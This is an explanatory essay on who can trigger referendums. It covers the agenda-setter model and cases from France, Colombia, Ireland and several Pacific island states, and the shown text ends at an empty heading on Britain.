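# Who Can Call a Referendum: Required, Government-Called and Citizen-Forced Votes, and What They Suggest for AI Systems

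## What it means to hold the trigger

A referendum is a vote in which the electorate directly decides a public question, such as a law, a constitutional amendment or a treaty, instead of electing people to decide it. Most of the world's constitutions allow such votes in some form, according to *Direct Democracy* (Bulmer, 2017), a primer for constitution drafters from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Countries hold them at very different rates. By Bulmer's count, Luxembourg had held four since 1919, while Switzerland had held well over a hundred in a century.

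A law may require a referendum whenever a legislature makes a certain kind of change, a president, government or parliament may choose to hold one, or citizens may force one by collecting enough signatures. The rule that fixes who or what causes the vote is its trigger. The proposer is the party whose plan or powers the vote is about, usually a government or a legislature but sometimes a company that consults its users. A proposer that also holds the trigger can decide whether and when its own plan goes to voters.

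### The designs and their names

A mandatory referendum is a vote that the law requires whenever someone makes a listed kind of change. Constitutional amendments are the standard case, and Australia, Botswana and Ghana all require a vote on some or all of them. Iceland also requires one on any change to the status of the Lutheran Church. *Mandatory Referendum*, an entry in the Direct Democracy Navigator's online database of voting rules, describes a system in which the law launches the vote and the legislature controls its content. Legislators can sometimes avoid the vote. In their study of spending votes in the Swiss cantons, Feld and Matsusaka point out that a vote is required only when a new project costs more than a set sum, which leaves a sizeable loophole.

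A government-called referendum is one that a president, government or legislature chose to hold. Spain's constitution lets the government, with the consent of the lower house, hold an advisory vote on any political decision of special importance. Norway's constitution does not mention referendums, but Norway has held several under ordinary law. Many authors call these votes plebiscites, often disapprovingly. *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) leaves them out of its glossary, which covers only institutions that give citizens the power to propose or veto. Bulmer is right that governments usually hold such votes only when it suits them, but their motives need not be bad. South Africa's government used one in 1992 to show public approval for ending apartheid.

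Citizens who hold the trigger may be voting on somebody else's text or on their own. A veto referendum concerns a law that parliament has already passed, usually before it takes effect. Citizens determine the timing of the vote but not its content, as the Direct Democracy Navigator's *Veto Initiative* explains. A repeal referendum concerns a law in force, and voters may strike out all of it or, in Italy for instance, a part. In a popular initiative, citizens write the text themselves and also choose the timing. Some initiatives go straight to the ballot, while others go first to the legislature, which can adopt the proposal and so avoid a vote. Hug (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Initiatives*, listed nineteen American states with the direct kind and nine with the indirect, a few of them on both lists.

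The Direct Democracy Navigator's *How Does the Navigator Work?* says that scholars share neither a typology nor a vocabulary, so readers of the literature should check what each author means by these words. Bulmer uses "optional referendum" for a vote that those in power choose to hold, while other authors use it for nearly the opposite, a vote that citizens force against a law. Some triggers are also hard to classify. In Denmark, a third of the members of parliament can demand a referendum on something the majority has passed, and *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots*, a review of ways to improve the choice on the ballot, reports that scholars disagree on whether such a vote is top-down or bottom-up.

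### Rousseau's gap and Condorcet's answer

People often trace the referendum to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher who held that no law is valid unless the people ratify it in person. McKay (2023), in *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, shows that Rousseau never worked out a theory of these votes himself, and that rival camps have claimed him ever since. He thought the people should assemble only on dates fixed in advance or when the responsible magistrates convened them. This leaves a gap in his scheme, because he feared above all that a government would usurp the people's power to make law, and magistrates who were usurping it would have no reason to convene the one assembly that could stop them.

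The French constitution limited Napoleon Bonaparte's term as consul to ten years, and his defenders borrowed Rousseau's language of popular sovereignty to argue that a plebiscite could lift the limit. The Council of State recommended a question, but Bonaparte disliked it and revised it. Voters answered by signing their names in the Yes or No column of a register.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and revolutionary politician, had already drafted an alternative. His 1793 constitutional plan included a procedure he called the "censure of the people", which McKay describes. Any citizen who wanted to change a law, propose a new one or challenge an act of the representatives could write a proposal and gather fifty signatures. The signatures only had to show that the request deserved a hearing, not that the citizen was right. The local assembly of voters, which Condorcet called a primary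 assembly, had to meet the following Sunday. If it agreed, the proposal went to the other assemblies of the district, then to those of the region, and finally to the national legislature. If the legislature refused to take it up, every primary assembly in the republic would consider the same question. If they sided with the citizen, the legislature was considered to have lost the nation's trust, and new representatives would replace it. The new legislature would then consider the question again, and citizens could challenge its decision in the same way.

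So a single citizen could start the process, but only majorities could carry it forward. McKay considers the plan the most faithful development of Rousseau's ideas and the forerunner of both the repeal referendum and the indirect initiative. Calling it faithful is somewhat generous, since Rousseau thought the right to propose new laws should stay with the government. McKay answers that Rousseau's worry was the practical one that a state could hardly survive if any member could set its legislature in motion at will. Condorcet's requirement of successive majorities partly addresses that worry.

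### The powers that travel with the trigger

Bonaparte decided both that there would be a vote and what the question would be. These are separate powers, and a country can give them to different people, along with several other powers that affect the result.

Whoever writes the text of a proposal has a lot of influence, regardless of who forced the vote, because voters can normally only accept or reject it. The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, reports that the wording of the question can also affect the outcome, and that voters in doubt tend to keep things as they are. Some countries therefore have an electoral commission oversee the question.

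Whoever sets the date of a referendum has some control over who votes. Holding it on the day of a general election draws more voters, though they may judge the government instead of the question. A separate vote on an obscure subject may draw few. Whoever sets the date may also be able to repeat the vote. Palau voted on an agreement with the United States seven times between 1983 and 1990, and the agreement passed only on the eighth vote, in 1993, under easier rules.

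In an admissibility review, a court or other body decides whether a proposed vote may go ahead. Uruguay bars votes on fiscal policy, and Colombia bars votes on political amnesties. Such bans can have good reasons, such as protecting public finances, but someone has to decide whether a ban covers a given petition, and a right to force a vote is worth little if whoever decides answers to the proposer.

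The rules also set conditions for winning. A turnout quorum voids the result unless a set share of registered voters takes part. An approval quorum requires Yes votes from a set share of all registered voters, not just those who vote, and a rejection quorum does the same for No. Denmark requires constitutional changes to win a majority of votes cast that also amounts to 40 percent of the electorate. Bulmer argues that quorums stop a small, intense group from deciding for everyone else. But they also favour no change, and a turnout quorum in particular gives opponents a reason to stay at home, as they do in Italy. Federal countries may add a territorial test, such as Switzerland's double majority of voters and cantons.

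Someone also decides whether the result is binding. Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right in 1955, but in 1963 parliament passed a law to make the switch without holding another vote.

If voters say No, some existing law or budget usually stays in force. This fallback, the status quo, matters as much as anything above.

### The agenda-setter model

The standard explanation comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their example is a school board or town department that puts its budget to local voters and wants to spend as much as it can. Only the board can make a proposal, and if voters reject it, spending reverts to a level already set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call a party in this position the agenda setter and describe its offer as "take it or leave it".

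In a made-up example, policy runs from 0 to 100, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite point. The median voter, with half the electorate on either side, wants 50, the government wants 90, and the status quo is 20.

If the government can legislate without a vote, it enacts 90.

Now suppose the law requires a vote. The median voter wants 50 and the status quo is 20, so any proposal from 20 to 80 is at least as good for them as a No. At 80 the median voter is indifferent, which the usual convention counts as a Yes. Everyone who wants a number above 50 also votes Yes, so the proposal narrowly passes. At 81 the median voter and everyone who wants less would rather keep 20, so the proposal fails. The government knows this and proposes 80.

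If citizens can put forward their own text without spending money or effort, neither result is stable, because somebody can always propose a point nearer to 50 that a majority will prefer. Policy ends up at 50, and a government that expects this may as well enact 50 itself.

If the status quo is instead 60, a government left alone still enacts 90. Under a required vote, policy stays at 60, because a majority prefers 60 to any higher figure. With free citizen proposals, policy again moves to 50. The table also shows two other starting points.

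| Status quo | Government legislates alone | Law requires a vote on the government's proposal | Citizens can propose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 90 | 60 | 50 |

A veto protects voters only against changes that the median voter likes less than the status quo. With a status quo of 20, policy ends up as far from the median voter's ideal of 50 after the referendum as before it, and the government gets all the gain from the change. Only the right to propose brings policy to the median voter's ideal whatever the status quo.

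The column for required votes also shows why Romer and Rosenthal got their oddest result, that a fallback worse for voters is better for the proposer. When the status quo is 0, voters dislike the result of a No so much that the government gets its full 90, as though there had been no vote. This is why Romer and Rosenthal suggested that voters can do better when a board may levy some tax without asking them, since this raises the fallback. In Oregon, for example, a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote and needed yearly approval for anything above it. The amount depended on the district's finances in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year, and was zero in many districts. Their model predicted that, among otherwise similar districts, those with a low 1916 base would spend more decades later. In 1978 they were still developing the test of this prediction.

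The government-called referendum has no column of its own. A government that can enact 90 by statute gains nothing in policy by asking voters, so it will ask only when it wants something a statute cannot supply, such as public endorsement. But if parliament refuses to move from 20 and the president may put the question directly to voters, policy jumps to 80. The referendum then removes a check on the president instead of adding one.

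A veto referendum would give the same results as a mandatory one if gathering signatures took no money or effort. It does take some, and this burden matters most for initiatives. Hug measures it in policy distance, so suppose that gathering signatures and campaigning is as bad for the organisers as a policy 10 points further from the one they want. If they want 50 and the law is at 60, replacing it would gain them 10 points, which only offsets the burden. The government therefore enacts 60, and nobody collects signatures.

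Organisers who want 20 are more dangerous to the government, and not obviously better for the median voter. If the law is at 60, they can win with a text just above 40 and gain nearly 20 points. The government has to stop at about 55 to deter them, and if it misjudges them, policy ends up on the other side of the median. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out in 1978 that where a new proposal is expensive to produce, as in California, the organisers of an initiative control the agenda. So small departures from the median survive under an initiative, but large ones should not, provided someone can pay to challenge them.

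Forcing a vote can take a lot of money. California requires signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, more than half a million names, which Bulmer thinks is difficult to reach without professional collectors. *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots* mentions backers who spent as much as two million dollars to qualify an initiative there. The difficulty can also change, and the legislatures that initiatives constrain can propose the changes. Matsusaka (2024) collected the constitutional amendments on initiative and referendum rights that American state legislatures proposed from 1955 through 2022, and sorted them by whether they made it harder or easier to propose and approve ballot measures.

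If the model is roughly right, much of an initiative's effect will come before any vote, because legislatures will change policy to avoid losing. Matsusaka calls this the indirect channel, to distinguish it from the laws that voters pass. Hug interprets the record of American initiatives the same way. Only slightly more than 40 percent of those on state ballots between 1981 and 1990 passed, but policy in initiative states seemed to track voters' preferences more closely on some issues.

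These results may not hold outside the model, which makes strong assumptions. It places policy on a single line. Hug thinks this is hardly restrictive because many jurisdictions limit each ballot measure to one subject, but the assumption fails when a proposer can bundle a popular measure with an unpopular one. The figure of 80 also depends on voters disliking a policy 10 points above their favourite point exactly as much as one 10 points below it. Romer and Rosenthal's general result rests on a weaker assumption, that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

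A bigger worry is that voters may lack information. The example assumes the median voter can tell 80 from 81. Lupia (1992) worked out conditions under which, if voters have any uncertainty at all, a proposer with sole control of the agenda leaves them choosing between the status quo and the proposer's own favourite policy. In the example, the proposer would then put 90 on the ballot. It might not pass, because the ACE Project found that doubtful voters lean towards the status quo.

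The model also assumes that everybody votes, that they vote only once, and that they vote sincerely, meaning for whichever option they prefer on the question asked. Quorums undermine this by making abstention a tactic, and Palau's eight votes violate the assumption of a single vote. Romer and Rosenthal relaxed two of their own assumptions in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), which considers uncertain turnout and a setter who can exploit a series of votes.

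Finally, the example assumes that the government wants 90. If it wanted 50, every column would read 50. Feld and Matsusaka conclude that mandatory referendums have no effect where officials already follow the median voter. Initiatives might even do harm there. Hug describes a model by Matsusaka and McCarty in which neither the government nor its challengers know exactly where the median voter stands. In that model, the right to propose an initiative helps voters when the government pursues its own ends, but it can leave them worse off when the government is already trying to serve them.

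## France and Colombia: presidents who can call a vote

The French constitution of 1958 provides for national referendums mainly through Article 11, which covers bills, and Article 89, which covers constitutional amendments. Every national referendum under this constitution has happened because a president chose to hold it. Colombia's president can also call a vote, but only if the Senate agrees.

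### Article 11

A referendum under Article 11 begins with a proposal to the president, either from the government while Parliament is sitting or from the two chambers jointly. The bill must concern the organisation of the public authorities, reforms of economic, social or environmental policy and the public services that contribute to it, or the ratification of a treaty that would affect how French institutions work. If the government made the proposal, it makes a statement in each chamber, and members debate it without voting. The president then decides whether to put the bill to voters. If they approve it, the president must promulgate it within fifteen days.

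Formally, the president must wait for someone else to propose a referendum, but the president appoints the prime minister, and a loyal government will propose whatever the president wants. Josende (2025), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à protéger la Constitution*, a report for the Senate's law committee, writes that Parliament has no role when the president takes the initiative under Article 11. The decision does not need a minister's countersignature. The proposal requirement matters mainly when the president's opponents control the government.

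Josende lists eight votes under this procedure.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 1961 | Self-determination for Algeria | Yes |
| 8 April 1962 | Évian Accords on Algeria | Yes |
| 28 October 1962 | Direct election of the president | Yes |
| 27 April 1969 | Reform of the Senate and the regions | No |
| 23 April 1972 | Enlargement of the European Economic Community | Yes |
| 6 November 1988 | Status of New Caledonia | Yes |
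| 20 September 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | Yes |
| 29 May 2005 | Treaty establishing a constitution for Europe | No |

Pochon's *Rapport sur la proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à instaurer un référendum* (2026), written for the National Assembly's law committee, gives the total as nine but does not list the votes. Presidents since 2005 have chosen not to call a referendum. In April 2022 Emmanuel Macron said he did not rule one out on pensions or any other reform, according to the Revue politique et parlementaire. Two months later he failed to win an absolute majority in the Assembly, and The Conversation's *Et si les citoyens participaient aux référendums initiés par le président* raised the possibility that he would use Article 11 to give difficult reforms more legitimacy. His government raised the pension age in 2023 without a referendum.

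The list of subjects rules out some votes that politicians want, and immigration is the usual example. Laurent Fabius, then president of the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French laws, said in 2024 that Article 11 did not allow a referendum on migration policy. Europe 1's *La Constitution empêche-t-elle vraiment de faire un référendum sur l’immigration* suggests that a narrow question about welfare payments to immigrants might qualify. But such a list binds a president only if somebody can enforce it in time.

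### Why nobody stopped de Gaulle in 1962

Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, in place of a college of about 80,000 elected officials. This meant amending the constitution, and under Article 89 both chambers would have had to agree first. The parties opposed the change, so de Gaulle used Article 11 instead, arguing that the bill concerned the organisation of the public authorities. The Conseil d'État, which advises governments on the legality of their bills, gave an unfavourable opinion, which he ignored. The Assembly passed a motion of censure and brought down the government that had proposed the referendum, but de Gaulle stayed in office and the vote went ahead. After voters approved the bill, the president of the Senate referred it to the Constitutional Council. The Council declined jurisdiction because it regarded laws adopted by referendum as a direct expression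 of national sovereignty.

In 2000 the Council claimed the power to examine, before a vote, the decree by which a president calls voters to the polls, at least where waiting until afterward would seriously weaken its oversight or disrupt the working of the public authorities. Josende notes that the case law still leaves the limits of this power unclear.

Marine Le Pen, a candidate in the French presidential election of April and May 2027, wants to amend the constitution on immigration by referendum under Article 11, because the Senate might well reject her text. Richard Ferrand, the president of the Constitutional Council, said in October 2026 that only Article 89 can change the constitution. Jordan Bardella, who leads Le Pen's party, replied that Ferrand could not prevent the vote, as Boursorama's *Préférence nationale et politique migratoire* (2026) reports. Schoettl (2026), who was the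 Council's secretary general for ten years, disagrees with Bardella in *Réviser la Constitution en s’en remettant au peuple* and expects the Council's case law to block such a referendum well before anyone votes. A president who defied the Council would also need mayors and polling officials to defy it, and one constitutional lawyer in Boursorama's *En révisant la Constitution par référendum, le RN au pouvoir ouvrirait une* (2026) says they could face prosecution for helping to run an illegal referendum.

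Socialist senators tried to settle the question with a bill confining constitutional amendments to Article 89, but the Senate's law committee declined to adopt it in October 2025. The committee objected that the senators had openly aimed the bill at one party, and called the text a "paper barrier" because no court would enforce it. The enforcement objection is stronger. Most French constitutional lawyers already think the 1962 procedure was irregular, so clearer wording would add little unless a court could act on it before the vote.

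### Article 89 and the way round a referendum

Article 89 requires a referendum only on constitutional amendments put forward by members of Parliament. The president can also put forward an amendment, on the prime minister's proposal. Both chambers must pass any amendment in identical terms. If it came from the president, the president can then submit it either to voters or to Congress, a joint sitting of deputies and senators at Versailles, where it needs three-fifths of the votes cast. Presidents have chosen Congress for 22 of the 23 amendments that Josende lists under Article 89. The other, which shortened the presidential term to five years, went to a referendum in 2000.

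If members of Parliament wrote the amendment, Article 89 requires a referendum, and the president may not use Congress instead. No such referendum has ever taken place, because no amendment of this kind has got that far. Even if one did, the president might not call the required vote. Josende's committee thought it highly improbable that the president would put the senators' bill to a referendum. France also requires a referendum before it approves a new country's accession to the European Union, unless three-fifths of each chamber agree to let Parliament decide by the Congress procedure.

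The choice of route also lets presidents proceed after a defeat. In 2005 nearly 55 percent of French voters rejected the treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. In February 2008 Congress approved the constitutional amendment France needed to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which kept much of the rejected text. Before his election in 2007, Nicolas Sarkozy had said he would take a new treaty to Parliament, so he could claim some mandate for this. Pochon still thinks the failure to heed the 2005 result destroyed the referendum's remaining credibility in France.

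Presidents also control the timing. In 2011 both chambers passed an amendment that would have required annual budgets to follow a multi-year path back to balance. Sarkozy never convened Congress to adopt it, because he was not sure of a three-fifths majority. The constitution sets no deadline for convening Congress, so the 2011 votes still count, as Vibration's *Une révision constitutionnelle peut-elle attendre quinze ans avant d’être adoptée* (2026) explains. Congress could only adopt or reject the old text. In November 2026 Macron said that he might bring the amendment back in January if markets were still volatile, according to Boursorama's *Pour Emmanuel Macron, une règle d'or à contretemps* (2026). He would leave office a few months later, and the rule would bind his successors. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, supports the rule but doubts the timing, partly because the membership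 of both chambers has changed since 2011. Bruno Retailleau, the conservative presidential candidate, had wanted a referendum on it, as Boursorama's *Budget : Macron envisage d'inscrire une "règle d'or" dans la Constitution* (2026) notes, but nothing obliges Macron to hold one.

### The shared initiative gives citizens no trigger

In 2008 France amended its constitution to add the shared-initiative referendum. The committee that had recommended it the year before wanted to widen democracy while involving members of Parliament from the start.

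1. A fifth of the members of Parliament put forward a bill.
2. The Constitutional Council checks that enough members support it, that its subject is on the Article 11 list and that nothing in it violates the constitution. The bill may not repeal a provision that became law less than a year ago, or return to a subject on which voters rejected a proposal in the past two years.
3. Supporters have nine months to collect the signatures of a tenth of registered voters.
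4. If they succeed, Parliament has six months to examine the bill. The president has to call a referendum only if the two chambers do not both examine it at least once.

To examine a bill is not to pass it. Each chamber can debate the text, reject it, and so prevent the referendum.

Parliament took five years to pass the law that put the procedure into operation, and the procedure has never led to a referendum. By February 2026 the Council had checked six bills and cleared one, in May 2019. That bill would have made the running of the Paris airports a national public service to stop the government from privatising them. The campaign drew a lot of political and press attention, but it did not gain the support of a tenth of the electorate within nine months.

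The Council stopped the other five before anyone could sign. In 2022 it rejected a bill for an extra tax on large companies' exceptional profits because it did not consider this a reform of economic policy under Article 11. In 2023 it rejected two bills that would have capped the pension age at 62 while the government was raising it to 64. It reasoned that 62 was still the legal age when members filed the bills, so a cap would change nothing and was not a reform. In 2024 it rejected a bill that would have made many foreigners wait for social benefits because it found that the bill disproportionately infringed constitutional requirements.

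The 2024 case is a fair argument for reviewing petitions before a vote, but the constitution does not provide for this review when the president puts a bill to voters under Article 11. Any power the Council has over the president's decree comes from its own case law.

Citizens cannot start this procedure, because the bill has to come from members of Parliament, and Parliament can end it by giving the bill one reading in each chamber. Signatures from a tenth of the electorate can at most oblige Parliament to debate the bill. The procedure is also too slow to work as a veto. Opponents of a law that has just taken effect would have to wait a year to file, and could then need nine months for signatures and six for Parliament, a total of 27 months without counting the Council's review.

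### Proposals to move the trigger

Macron said in 2023 that he favoured opening Article 11 to more subjects, which would give presidents more questions to choose from without changing who can call a vote. Benjamin Morel, a public lawyer quoted in Public Sénat's *Référendum sur l’immigration, primauté du droit national*, thinks that much of the political class now agrees with opening it. François (2023), in *Référendum : comment réformer l’article 11 de la constitution*, objected that a reform could not simply widen the list of subjects and lower the thresholds of the shared initiative.

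Egger and Magni-Berton think the most likely reform is a mandatory referendum on every constitutional amendment. France would only have to delete the paragraph of Article 89 that allows approval by Congress instead. Madagascar did this in 2010 and Mali in 2023, and both had based their constitutions partly on the French one. Deputies behind a bill in the current Assemblée nationale make a legal argument that also supports this reform. They say Article 89 treats the referendum as the rule and Congress as the exception.

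A mandatory referendum would take a choice away from the president and change who can block an amendment. In Congress, a minority of just over two-fifths can block one. On the referendum route, an amendment needs only ordinary majorities in both chambers and then a majority of voters. The budget rule of 2011 had already passed both chambers, but Sarkozy gave up because a three-fifths majority in Congress looked doubtful. Under a mandatory referendum, the parliamentary opposition could no longer have blocked the rule itself and would have had to win over the voters. The reform would also leave open the route de Gaulle took, through Article 11.

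Pochon's report concerns a more radical bill, which the Assembly's law committee adopted with changes in February 2026. Any registered voter could file a complete draft of a law or constitutional amendment. If the Constitutional Council cleared the draft and enough people signed it within twelve months, a panel of randomly selected citizens would prepare neutral information for voters. The president would have to hold the referendum between three months and a year later, and Parliament could not prevent it by debating the text. To pass, a constitutional amendment would need a majority that included at least 35 percent of registered voters. Separately, one percent of registered voters could force a vote on a newly passed law by signing within a month.

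This would let French citizens trigger a referendum without going through Parliament. It is hard to say how useful this would be, because the bill leaves Parliament to set the signature threshold for new proposals in a later law.

All of these reforms would have to pass under Article 89, which gives each chamber a veto. In 1984 François Mitterrand announced a plan to widen Article 11, but he had to abandon it after the Senate rejected it twice.

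### Colombia's condition and Ecuador's results

Colombia's president needs the Senate's consent to hold a national vote of this kind, called a popular consultation. In 2025, after Congress had blocked his labour reform, President Gustavo Petro asked the Senate to let him put the reform's main points to voters. The Senate refused. Petro called the consultation by decree anyway, but the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, suspended the decree before the vote could take place. He withdrew it after Congress passed a labour reform.

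De Gaulle and Petro both faced opposition in the legislature and looked for a legal way around it. But a Colombian court stopped Petro's decree before the vote, so the Senate's refusal stood. The threat of a consultation may still have helped Petro, since Congress passed a reform while he was making it, though nobody can tell what Congress would have done otherwise.

Presidents who succeed in calling a referendum can still lose it. In Ecuador, President Daniel Noboa put eleven questions to voters in April 2024, mostly about crime and security, and won nine of them. In November 2025 he asked four more, including whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and voters rejected all four.

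Noboa's defeat was not unusual. In 2016, the political scientist David Altman counted 109 votes that Latin American authorities had launched over the previous forty years. Voters approved 64 and rejected 45. The count includes mandatory referendums, so it does not show how often presidents lose votes they chose to hold, but it suggests that authorities do not always get the answer they want. Altman concludes that these votes are less open to manipulation than people think.

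The usual defence of letting a president call a referendum is that it lets voters settle disputes between the president and the legislature. Both may have a mandate from voters and still disagree for years. The constitutional scholars Guy Carcassonne and Marc Guillaume, whom Josende quotes, write that de Gaulle saw Article 11 as an instrument of national arbitration and as a link between the people and their president. He took the link seriously enough to resign when he lost the 1969 referendum, as voters knew he would. On this view, a consent rule like Colombia's is a mistake because it gives a veto to the body whose obstruction the president wants to overcome.

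Presidents are less accountable for referendum results than de Gaulle's resignation in 1969 suggests. He chose to resign, whereas Jacques Chirac stayed in office after losing in 2005. Hugo Chávez lost a vote on constitutional reforms in Venezuela in December 2007, announced the same night that he would try again as many times as necessary, and won another vote in early 2009. Counts of defeats also leave out the votes that presidents never called because they expected to lose.

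The argument from deadlock is better, but it depends on why the legislature refuses. Its members may be out of step with voters, or they may be doing what the constitution expects of them. Altman complains that leaders use these votes to get round parliaments and courts, though he thinks weak institutions usually come first and make the misuse possible. Even when a majority prefers the president's plan to the status quo, the plan may be far from what most voters want. In the numerical example above, a president who could go round parliament moved policy from 20 to 80, although the median voter wanted 50.

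## Ireland and Britain: votes the law requires

Article 46 of the Irish constitution requires a referendum on every amendment, after a bill that starts in the Dáil, the lower house, has passed both houses of Parliament. Under Article 47, a simple majority of the votes cast decides the result, with no turnout quorum. An Irish government that doubts voters will approve an amendment can't pass it through Parliament alone, whereas a French president can usually take it to Congress instead. Removing the referendum requirement would itself take a referendum, because the requirement is part of the constitution. Cahill (2023), in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, counts forty-one referendums since the constitution was adopted in 1937, twelve of them between 2009 and 2019.

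### What an Irish government still controls

Irish law requires a vote on an amendment once it has been proposed, but a government with a majority in the Dáil largely decides whether one is proposed. The government also writes the text and sets the polling day.

Irish citizens cannot put a subject on the ballot themselves. Article 27 of the *Constitution of Ireland* (1937) lets a majority of senators and a third of the Dáil jointly ask the president not to sign certain ordinary bills, as a step towards a referendum. So if the government is satisfied with current policy, it proposes nothing, and voters who want a change never get a vote.

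Irish voters can still reject what a government proposes. On 8 March 2024 they rejected two amendments that had broad political support and had polled well. One would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to families founded on "durable relationships", and 67.7 percent voted No. The other would have replaced a passage on women's role in the home with a neutral commitment to "strive to support" family carers, and 73.9 percent voted No. Egger and Magni-Berton attribute both defeats to vague drafting, citing exit polls in which voters were uneasy about the wording and how much it would leave to judges.

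Voters who wanted the old passage about women in the home removed, but thought the replacement too weak, had to choose between two texts they disliked. These results therefore do not show that three-quarters of Irish voters liked the old passage. It stays until a government chooses to try again.

Governments can also hold a second referendum on the same question. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001 and its Treaty of Lisbon in 2008. Each time, the government negotiated with the other member states, held another referendum and won it. A No vote in Ireland is therefore not necessarily final, but the government had to return to the voters before it could ratify either treaty, whereas France ratified Lisbon without a referendum.

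### Crotty v An Taoiseach

Those treaties went to Irish voters because of a lawsuit. The constitution requires a referendum on amendments, so a treaty needs one only if Ireland cannot ratify it without amending the constitution. The government is the first to judge whether an amendment is needed.

In 1986 the twelve members of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, agreed a treaty called the Single European Act. It moved some decisions from unanimity to majority voting and committed members to co-operate on foreign policy. Garret FitzGerald's Irish government decided that Parliament could approve it. Several prominent lawyers called for a referendum, but FitzGerald, who had recently suffered two referendum setbacks, resisted, according to The Irish Times' *A quarter of a century of voter power*.

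Raymond Crotty, a university lecturer, asked the High Court to stop the government from ratifying the treaty. The state had an aircraft waiting to take the ratification papers to Italy, and once they arrived the treaty would be almost immune from legal challenge. A judge granted a temporary injunction on Christmas Eve. In February 1987 three High Court judges ruled that Crotty lacked standing, the right to bring the case. While they were still delivering their judgment, his lead counsel went to the Supreme Court and obtained an order that kept the aircraft on the ground.

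The Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) held that Crotty did have standing because the legislation would affect every citizen, so he did not need to show special injury to himself. The judges then had to decide what voters had agreed to in 1972, when they approved an amendment allowing Ireland to join the European Communities. Crotty argued that any later change to the treaties needed a new vote. The government argued that by agreeing to join a developing organisation, voters had accepted in advance its development within the original scope and objectives of the treaties. The court took a position between them, holding that Ireland could accept treaty changes without a vote as long as they did not alter the "essential scope or objectives" of the Communities. All five judges thought the voting changes met this test.

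The judges split three to two on foreign policy, which the 1972 amendment did not cover. Chief Justice Finlay, in the minority, pointed out that the treaty obliged Ireland to consult its partners but did not let them override its decisions. The majority held that the constitution gave the government its power over foreign policy and did not allow it to restrict that power by treaty. Judge Hederman wrote that the organs of the state were guardians of their powers, "not the disposers of them".

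This ruling stopped the government from ratifying the treaty but did not call a referendum. In the Dáil that day, members asked the government either to bring in a referendum bill or to renegotiate the treaty (Oireachtas, *Private Notice Questions*, 1987). The government chose a referendum and set it for 26 May, as a British minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1987). Voters approved the amendment.

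Crotty, a citizen who held no office and whose lawyers worked in a tradition of taking such cases without pay, could get a court to decide whether the government's plan needed a vote. In France in 1962, the Constitutional Council refused to examine de Gaulle's referendum after the vote. Crotty's case succeeded because the Irish courts were willing to act before ratification and he went to court just in time.

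### Legislators who wanted longer terms

A required vote ought to be most useful when legislators propose something that benefits themselves. Recent votes in small island states test this.

In Niue, a self-governing Pacific state with close ties to New Zealand, a constitutional amendment must win a two-thirds majority in parliament twice, at least thirteen weeks apart, and then pass a referendum. In August 2024 voters decided on four amendments. They approved renaming the premier the prime minister (51 percent in favour) and clarifying who audits the public accounts (58 percent). But 69 percent voted against enlarging the cabinet from four ministers to six, and 71 percent voted against extending the parliamentary term from three years to four, a change that would have applied at once to the members who had voted for it.

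The voters' rejection is strong evidence for the design, because two-thirds of the legislature had backed the longer term twice and it would have become law without the referendum. Voters accepted two amendments the same day, so they were not rejecting everything.

The Maldives had a similar case in 2026. Its parliament voted to shorten its own term so that parliamentary and presidential elections would be held together. The government said this would save money, and the opposition said it would tighten the ruling party's control of parliament. The constitution required a referendum, in which 68.54 percent voted No, according to provisional figures in The Wire's *Maldives rejects simultaneous polls, opposition wins more local seats*.

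In October 2025, voters in Nauru rejected an extension of parliamentary terms from three years to four, as Niue's voters had before them. The change needed two-thirds of the vote but got 44.7 percent, with 3,714 people voting Yes and 4,601 voting No. Egger and Magni-Berton see a consistent pattern in which Pacific electorates use required referendums to stop legislatures from entrenching themselves.

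Nauru's parliament then extended its term to four years without the voters' approval. In December 2025 President David Adeang introduced a new Article 84A, which allows parliament to recall an amendment that has failed at a referendum, provided at least 40 percent of voters supported it. All 19 members voted for the article on 26 March 2026. Five days later they used it to pass the extension, again unanimously, according to the Pacific news service PINA's *Nauru passes Constitutional changes, extends Parliament term to four years* (2026). The report mentions no referendum on Article 84A itself.

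Adeang proposed the 40 percent bar two months after the extension was known to have won 44.7 percent. The government argued that frequent elections are expensive and disrupt planning, and that other stable democracies have terms of four or five years. These are reasonable arguments for a four-year term, but not for letting parliament overrule voters who had rejected one. Little opposition remains to object. ABC News' *Nauru's president has no political opponents* (2026) reports that Adeang announced in November 2026 that every opposition lawmaker had joined his government.

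Voters in both countries blocked a longer term, but only Nauru's legislature found a way to reverse the result. A required vote protects voters only if the rule requiring it is at least as hard to change as the things it covers. An Irish government that wanted a provision like Article 84A would have to put it to a referendum first.

Voters sometimes approve changes that help politicians. In May 2024 Vanuatu held its first constitutional referendum, on two amendments meant to stop members of parliament from constantly switching parties. One takes away the seats of members who leave their party or are expelled from it, and the other requires independents to join a party within three months. Critics thought this gave party leaders too much power over members, but about 60 percent of voters approved each amendment. Opponents complained that the government had paid only for the Yes campaign and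 had published the texts late. The Supreme Court dismissed their challenges before polling day.

The timing of a required vote can also weaken it. The Marshall Islands planned to vote on seven amendments on the day of its 2023 general election but did not hold the vote until April 2025, when about 10 percent of registered voters took part. Six amendments passed. The other, which would have made citizenship harder to obtain, won 64 percent but needed two-thirds.

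### Britain's referendum lock

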